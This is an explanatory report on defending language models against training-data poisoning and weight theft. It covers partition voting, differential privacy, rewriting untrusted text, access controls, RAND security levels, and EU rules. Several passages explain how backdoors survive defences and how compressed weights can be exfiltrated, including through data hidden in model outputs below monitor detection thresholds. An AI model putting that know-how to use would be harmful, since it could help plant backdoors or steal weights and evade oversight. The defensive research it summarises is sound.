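A developer could risk restarting from a later checkpoint. In the 250-document experiment, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor. The hundredth of 250 randomly placed documents appears on average about 40 per cent of the way through, so restarting just before that point would avoid repeating about 40 per cent of the run. However, the number needed varies with the planted behaviour and the training settings, so the developer would have to test the checkpoint with the trigger. This is possible only if the investigation has revealed the trigger.

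Hashes can show that a checkpoint has not changed since the developer saved it, but not that it is the "known good state" that NCSC describes, since it may contain poison that nobody has reported yet. Keeping more checkpoints gives the developer more points to return to, but each one is another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

### Adoption and cost

Little public evidence exists on how many AI developers use these controls. The UK government reports that 80 per cent of respondents to its consultation endorsed its plan for a Code and a global standard, and that support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. Those figures measure approval among people who chose to reply, not how many companies follow the principles.

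Several large image datasets had no hashes in 2023, and most of the popular download scripts for two datasets that did have hashes could not check them. Lack of security training may be part of the problem. OpenSSF writes that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers do, and that current tools leave gaps when developers apply them to machine learning.

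NCSC says secure-by-design practice requires "significant resources" but prevents costly redesigns later, though it gives no figures for either. A rough calculation for hashing a training corpus suggests that computing power is a small part of the cost. At about four bytes per token, a corpus of 11 trillion tokens takes up 44 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would take about 12 hours, and many cores in parallel would need only minutes. The SHA-256 hashes of a billion documents would take up 32 gigabytes.

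Checkpoints take up more space because resuming training requires extra numbers that the training program uses to adjust the weights. The total is often about 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly a terabyte per checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte a month, storing 100 checkpoints would cost about $2,000 a month, which is little compared with the cost of training such a model.

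Staff time is probably the larger expense. Someone has to review library updates, protect signing keys, investigate failed checks and persuade suppliers to keep compatible records. NCSC expects AI projects to accumulate many engineering shortcuts because they develop quickly and lack well-established protocols. Adding provenance later may mean reconstructing records that nobody kept, which may be impossible if a source web page has since changed.

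## Training methods that limit the influence of any one source

Provenance records help developers remove poisoned documents once someone has identified them. Developers can also try to train a model so that no small group of documents can change it much, whether or not anyone knows which documents are poisoned. Poisoning then has less effect, and the model reveals less about its training data because an attacker can't recover a document from weights that barely depend on it.

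Voting among separately trained models and differential privacy both put a mathematically guaranteed limit on any one source's influence. Rewriting untrusted text and limiting each source's share of the training data require fewer resources but offer no guarantee. All of these methods can also keep the model from learning something it should, because a rare true fact can look much like a rare poisoned one during training.

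### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into k parts, trained a separate model on each part, and took the models' most common answer. A hash of each record determines its part, so adding a record never moves the others. A fixed training order and fixed random seeds make training repeatable. A poisoned record can therefore affect only one of the k models.

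Suppose 1,000 models vote on a question, and the winning answer gets 700 votes and the runner-up 200. At worst, one poisoned document makes one model switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 500 by two. After 250 such switches, each answer has 450 votes. If ties go to the original winner, the vote tolerates 250 poisoned documents. If they go to the runner-up, it tolerates 249. In general, the number tolerated is

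r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two answers, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, because it removes a record from one part and may add one to another. The same vote therefore tolerates only about 125 altered documents.

The proof assumes that a single document gives the attacker complete control of a model and that the attacker knows everything about the training, so a cleverer attack can't do better within the limit. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. But the limit applies to each input separately, so a large majority on an ordinary question doesn't guarantee the answer to the same question with a trigger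 added. The guarantee also means only that the poison hasn't changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

The limit can be at most half the number of models, so splitting the data into more parts allows a stronger guarantee but leaves each model with less to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs.

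| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote was wrong on most images |

A model can learn to read digits from a few dozen examples, but it needs more to recognise photographs. If a task takes n examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can be split to train about N/n useful models, and their majority vote tolerates at most half that many poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can improve on this approach by more than a constant factor.

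These image results are dated, and researchers have since refined the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger guarantees by using each example in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate the most harm that changed labels could do.

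### Voting with language models

Large language models would be much less capable if developers split the pretraining corpus into 1,000 parts and trained a separate model on each. An 11-trillion-token corpus would leave 11 billion tokens for each part. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with about 550 million parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models to answer each question. If a fact appeared in only one document, at most one model would learn it, and the other 999 would outvote that model.

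Voting is also harder with text than with image labels, because two models may give the same advice in different words and split the vote. If the models vote on one token at a time instead, they must all wait for each result before continuing, and an attacker who changes an early token can change everything after it.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the method to fine-tuning and calculated how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful answer. This can be more than it takes to change the answer at all. In the example above, an attacker who wanted an answer that no model had chosen would need at least 350 votes to tie with the original winner.

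They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the group choose a different tool call. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 models, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. They picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning.

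On one graphics processor, the group of models took 150 seconds to produce an answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computing. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the group about six times faster, but cut its accuracy to 54 per cent and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

All 500 models started from the same pretrained model. A backdoor in that model could affect every vote, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

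Ghitu and Wicker also tried an existing attack that poisoned 10 per cent of a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, far more than any guarantee covered. Where the attack worked best on a single model, voting among 20 models cut its success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent. Voting tends to suppress a behaviour that each model shows less than half the time. But it would reinforce a behaviour that most of the models had learned, so a stronger attack on every part of the dataset could make voting counterproductive.

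Splitting the data into only a few parts might still help with pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents fell at random into ten parts, each part would receive about 25, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the 250-document experiment. An attacker would need roughly 2,500 documents to put 250 in each part. This is an extrapolation from models trained on the whole dataset, and the formal guarantee for ten models would cover at most five poisoned documents.

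### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. It requires some randomness in training, so that the same data can produce many different models. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

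Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

A smaller ε means the record makes less difference to the probabilities. The δ term, which is usually tiny, allows for an exception. The limit still holds after any processing that doesn't use the original data, so an attacker can't weaken it by asking more questions.

Suppose one record contains a secret six-digit number. Someone without access to a model trained on that record has a one in a million chance of guessing the number. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so access to the model can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. In membership inference, an attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that the record was in the training data can become at most about 88 per cent sure, ignoring δ.

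Developers usually train such models with a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each batch, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, then takes three further steps:

1. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, by multiplying gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
2. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every weight's total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is a chosen constant.
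3. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.

If the clipping threshold C is 1, a poisoned example with a gradient of length 50 has no more influence on the update than an ordinary one with a gradient of length 1. The noise added to the update makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the training data.

### How the guarantee weakens for many records

The definition covers a change to one record. To extend it to m records, one can change them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Each step multiplies the probability by up to e^ε, so the main factor grows to e^(mε), and the δ term also grows.

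| Records changed | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 250 | 12 | about 10¹⁰⁸ | about 10²¹⁷ |

If clean training had a one in a billion chance of producing a certain backdoor, 250 poisoned records could raise that chance to about 12 in a billion at ε = 0.01, ignoring the δ term. At ε = 1, the formula's upper limit on the probability is far above 100 per cent, so it is useless.

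The guarantee at ε = 1 doesn't rule out a successful attack with 250 records. Clipping and noise may still stop the attack in practice, but a developer would have to test that.

### The cost of private training

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, is the main example of private pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) described it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 10 billion.

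The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one document or person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. For a sequence repeated seven times, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would occupy two or three sequences, which further weakens the guarantee against them.

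Private training needs very large batches because the noise stays the same size while the useful signal grows with the number of examples. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. It processed about 53 trillion tokens including repeats, roughly four times the size of its 13-trillion-token dataset.

The noise also affects every weight. With VaultGemma's settings and C = 1, its total length is about 19,000 across a billion weights, but would be about 600 across an add-on with a million weights. This helps explain why private fine-tuning works better when developers train only a small part of the model, as *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports. The paper also reports that a clear gap remains between private and non-private fine-tuning.

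VaultGemma achieved its privacy aim in one respect. Google tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, but found some in every non-private Gemma model it compared. Training for privacy lowered the model's quality. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the articles' claims against Wikipedia.

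| Test | Tested by | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Google | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | Google | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Google | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, AI articles | Ramesh and colleagues | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
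| Supported claims, science articles | Ramesh and colleagues | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Gemma 2 2B used the same data mixture as VaultGemma and scored 49.4 and 50.3 per cent on the two article tests, but it is twice the size. Still, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science test, even though it had probably been trained on the articles and GPT-2 was trained before they were created.

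Ramesh and colleagues found smaller losses when they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model privately. On science articles, the share of supported claims fell from 56.1 per cent without privacy to 53.5 per cent at ε = 8. On AI articles, it fell from 37.7 to 31.6 per cent, slightly below the 32.9 per cent the model scored before fine-tuning. The automated checker often disagreed with human reviewers about individual claims, but the reviewers also found more unsupported claims in a privately trained model's output.

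In another test, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The exact threshold doesn't apply to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2 with far more data and much larger batches.

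The same effect might stop a model from learning a rare backdoor, even when the formal guarantee is useless. But an ε small enough to guarantee protection against 250 documents would require far more noise than was used to train VaultGemma, and with current methods the model would probably learn very little.

### Rewriting untrusted text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each training example to try to remove a trigger or harmful answer while keeping the useful content. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested "open-book rewriting", in which the model rewrites each example using similar ones retrieved from a trusted collection as a guide. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten data.

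The researchers tested five known backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Open-book rewriting reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6 per cent with no defence to 30.7 per cent, while rewriting without trusted examples reduced it to 40 to 43 per cent. In a test on one attack, open-book rewriting increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing by 38.5 per cent. Models trained on a rewritten clean dataset did about as well on standard tests as models trained on the original, or slightly better.

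They also tested poison without a trigger, using a dataset in which 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. The poisoned models obeyed 57 to 76 per cent of harmful requests without open-book rewriting and 26 to 35 per cent with it. Two of the models had obeyed fewer than 3 per cent before the poisoning, so the defence restored only part of their safety.

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but it doesn't quantify the increase, so it can't establish how many poisoned documents the method will tolerate. Their main tests used existing attacks, not ones adapted to survive open-book rewriting.

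An attack can survive ordinary paraphrasing when its effect doesn't depend on a particular phrase. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested this with an attack that passes on a teacher model's preference for a chosen subject. In one test, GPT-4.1 named the chosen subject as its favourite in 64 per cent of answers after ordinary training, and in 44 per cent when another model had paraphrased every example first. In another test, paraphrasing cut the rate from 78 to 24 per cent. The study did not test open-book rewriting, and it usually assumed that the attacker had supplied the whole dataset.

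Rewriting also means the new model trains entirely on the rewriting model's outputs, which could pass on that model's hidden preferences even if the original data was clean.

Halloran and Bhatt tested only fine-tuning. Rewriting a pretraining corpus would take much more computing, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. An 8-billion-parameter model could then read and rewrite the whole corpus with about 8 per cent of the computing used to train a 70-billion-parameter model on it, not counting the trusted examples. Errors in the rewriting could be a bigger problem, since a model that smooths out odd text may also remove rare facts.

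### Limiting and ordering sources

Developers can cap the share of the training data that comes from any one website. A cap limits attacks that depend on the share of poisoned data. Attacks that degrade a model's general performance seem to work this way. Draganov and colleagues found the same pattern in their attack, which worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

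A cap does much less against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents. In a corpus of a billion documents, a cap of 0.001 per cent would allow 10,000 from each site. A cap strict enough to keep every site below 250 documents would remove almost all of Wikipedia. An attacker who knew about the cap could also spread documents across more sites. The Pravda network has at least 150 domains, so its operators would need only two documents on each to exceed 250.

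Voting would work better if it also limited each website's influence, as a cap does. If a developer assigned documents to parts by website, everything from one site would go to the same model. Levine and Feizi's argument would then apply to sites instead of documents. An operator with 150 domains could change at most 150 of 1,000 votes, however many pages it published. Training and running the models would still be expensive, and an attacker who edited pages on many trusted sites could still reach many parts.

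Developers can also put less trusted text early in training and finish with text they trust more. Training on clean data after poisoned data had mixed results in experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, and neither team directly tested ordering pretraining sources by trust. An attacker who knew the order could try to poison a source that the developer saves for the end.

Giving untrusted sources less weight has a more predictable effect. If a developer includes a random tenth of the documents from these sources, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned documents, the same increase that a filter catching 90 per cent of the poison would require. But the developer also loses 90 per cent of the clean documents from those sources. Giving trusted sources more weight amplifies any poison they contain. In a mixture like VaultGemma's, which could repeat a document up to seven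 times, 36 poisoned documents in a favoured source could become about 250.

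## Access and transfer controls for model weights

Differential privacy and voting limit how much a document can change the weights, but they don't stop anyone from copying them. To make copying harder, a developer can restrict which people and systems can read the weight files and limit how fast data can leave its machines. These controls don't stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

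The most detailed public guidance is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Its advice on access is still useful, but its judgements about hardware are more than two years old.

### Restricting who and what can read the weights

A developer first has to know where all the copies of its weights are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND recommends keeping weights in a few central stores, on machines that don't also run less secure software. That way, someone who breaks into the research code won't find the weights there.

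Most researchers don't need to read the weight files directly. They can send requests to a program that holds the weights and returns only results. The program needs careful design, because a seemingly harmless function that returns one chosen weight could leak the whole model if someone calls it a trillion times. For more flexible work, RAND suggests a server that runs any code but returns very little data, or an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in a storage device. To stop criminals and insiders, RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited servers, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights.

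A developer can also require two people to approve access, so that a thief can't get in with just one stolen account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

A thief with two accounts might propose a change from one and approve it from the other, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. RAND's safeguards against state attackers therefore include a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the software that protects the weights. This gives colleagues time to notice a change that an intruder proposes overnight.

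### Keeping weights encrypted while in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the machine, such as a cloud company's administrator, may then be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing uses a protected area in the hardware so that the administrator can't read the model weights. In the arrangement RAND recommends, this area generates the encryption key, never releases it, and runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answers. A flaw in the audited code could still expose the weights.

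The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was important. But in mid-2024, RAND considered it not yet ready for production use on graphics processors, and the versions available then did not protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

### How long a copy takes to leave

Model weights are much larger than passwords or source code, so limiting the rate of outgoing data slows their theft more. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

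Those nine days help only if the defender detects the theft before it finishes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day. A theft that takes T days then escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 5 per cent, a thief who needs 9.3 days has a 62 per cent chance of finishing undetected. To catch 95 per cent of such thefts, the defender would need p to be about 28 per cent.

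A tighter limit makes weak monitoring less of a problem. RAND gives the example of defending against state attackers by capping total output at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second, and a full copy would take 20 years. Hardware such as low-bandwidth cables would enforce the cap, so an intruder who controlled the software couldn't remove it.

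### Compression and hidden channels

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Companies need their compressed models to run efficiently, but a thief doesn't have that constraint and can later repair the damage from compression with more training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained the restored model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU fell by only 1.6 per cent. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the restored model's ability must have come from the compressed weights.

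At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model would take up about 144 gigabytes, a seventh of its original size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Uncompressed, 1 terabyte | Compressed, 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 2.9 years |

With 1.3 days to act, a defender would need a daily detection rate of about 89 per cent to catch 95 per cent of thefts. The main experiments used models with only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but larger models may compress better. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight. They base that estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing the restored model. RAND had already advised developers to set limits as if the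 weights were at least ten times smaller than their files.

Small allowances can also add up to a large one. RAND suggests giving up to 50 researchers a gigabyte of output each per month, but an intruder who took over all 50 accounts could remove the compressed model in about three months. Another of RAND's examples is much stricter, limiting total output to 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit would allow 10 gigabytes a year, while the researchers' quota would allow 600.

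A public service also has to send answers to its customers. Suppose 10 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, the amount Brown and colleagues assume for an average user. At 500 words a page and six bytes a word, that is 300 gigabytes a day, enough to use up an allowance of 50 gigabytes a year in four hours. The developer could spread the work over about 2,200 servers, each with its own allowance, but an intruder who controlled many of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

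Monitoring may not catch an intruder who hides model weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking that a server's answers are ones the model could have produced. The check has to tolerate small variations, because a model doesn't always compute exactly the same result twice. The researchers tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and concluded that it could provide strong protection at little extra cost.

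An attacker can still hide some data in the tolerated variations. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some attacks went undetected for 250 answers when they hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker with 10,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages a day, would need more than 1,500 years to collect the compressed model. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 13 pages. The check could therefore make bulk theft through text impractical but still let small secrets leak. Images, audio and video carry far more data per user, so they could hide more.

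Network limits do not stop someone from physically carrying the data out, and a compressed model of 144 gigabytes would fit on a memory card. At its higher levels, RAND bans phones and storage devices near the machines and requires guards on every route to them.

If these controls fail, the owner may still be able to trace the theft. Brown and colleagues favour forensic watermarks, marks in the weights that help investigators work out where a stolen copy came from. They found these cheap and reasonably robust, but a watermark helps only after the theft, and only if the owner can examine the copy.

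Transfer limits also do little to protect know-how, which takes up far less space than weights. A later RAND report describes research techniques as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them much harder to contain.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups its recommendations into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

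| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption, records of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few central stores, restricted software, approval by several people |
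| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated machines, output limits in hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on outside suppliers |

SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, because a state attacker may know of flaws that software makers haven't discovered.

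The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets out requirements for that level, but its publication doesn't show that any data centre meets them.

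### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The name comes from Anthropic's own scale, so it doesn't mean the company had reached RAND's SL3. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and said that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and related roles. That is close to RAND's figure for SL3, which is 5 per cent of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

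Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. It has not published the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to transfer its models' weights.

According to Anthropic, third parties audited the initial design of the controls and suggested improvements, and several of its security certifications also required audits. It also hires outside testers to simulate attacks, but its document doesn't include the auditors' or testers' findings. Meeting a certification's general standard doesn't prove that the controls would stop a particular group of criminals from stealing the weights.

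The protections also aren't designed to stop some important attackers. Anthropic said in its announcement that they are mainly meant for sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The underlying standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as states that specifically target Anthropic.

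The standard also does not cover theft by employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, though two-person approval makes theft harder for them. These employees are the people best placed to copy the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders.

Anthropic leaves out the strongest attackers because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning makes sense for a state that already has advanced weapons programmes, but it doesn't account for a state that passes the weights to someone less capable or uses them to help its own AI companies.

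OpenAI's statement that its shared code repository contains no weights is a narrower claim, and leaves open how well it protects them elsewhere.

### The argument over cost

Strict controls slow research. According to RAND, popular software for debugging models and studying their internal activity gives users full access to the weights, so it wouldn't meet SL3. Most backdoor scanners also need the weights, so tight security against theft can delay the search for poisoning. At SL5, engineers might have to leave a service broken because they couldn't connect an outside device to fix it.

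The experts disagreed about whether restricting access to weights was worth the drawbacks. Some said weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most. Others called that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND suggests that better software interfaces could reduce the conflict by letting more people use a model without being able to copy it.

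Competition makes companies less willing to accept security that slows their research. If security slows a company's research by 10 per cent, it loses about five weeks of progress a year to a rival that isn't slowed. But a theft could set it back much further. Suppose the company is 26 weeks ahead and a theft would wipe out that lead. Losing five weeks would then be worthwhile if it cut the annual risk of theft by more than about 20 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, and a company that thinks theft is unlikely would reasonably choose weaker security.

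That calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. Because a developer bears only part of that harm, it may spend too little on security. RAND adds that some of the strongest measures could take years to put in place. A developer that starts on them only once it has a clearly dangerous model may therefore have to either delay the model or protect it poorly.

### Openly released weights

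Once a developer has deliberately published a model's weights, keeping copies secret has no purpose, so RAND leaves such models out of its recommendations. Their users still need integrity protection, which hashes and signatures can provide. Requiring two people to approve a release also makes it harder for an insider to substitute a backdoored version.

This argument is sound once the weights are public, but it doesn't settle whether to publish them. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that open models help defenders and let outsiders find and fix flaws. Hugging Face, for example, recently used open models to investigate the break-in at the company because the safeguards on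 leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for a term used for such modified versions. A signature would let users tell a modified model from the original, but it wouldn't stop anyone from choosing the modified one.

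### The EU's security duty

A law can weaken the competition argument by imposing the same duty on every company in a market. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (those that could cause harm on a large scale) to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. An open licence doesn't exempt them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Once weights are public, the duty makes more sense as protection against tampering than against copying.

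The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that inadequate security can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 55 requires an adequate level of protection but doesn't set a transfer limit or a maximum number of people with access. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories.

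In late August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. According to Rhein-Zeitung, the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, and the requests covered security risks and possible copyright violations. The security questions followed incidents in which AI systems had attacked outside organisations, so they were not mainly about stolen weights. As of 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 notes that a request doesn't imply a company has broken the law.

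The European Commission doesn't want to rely only on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Such tests can show how a model behaves, but to find out whether someone could steal its weights, inspectors would also need to examine the developer's access records, networks and data centres.
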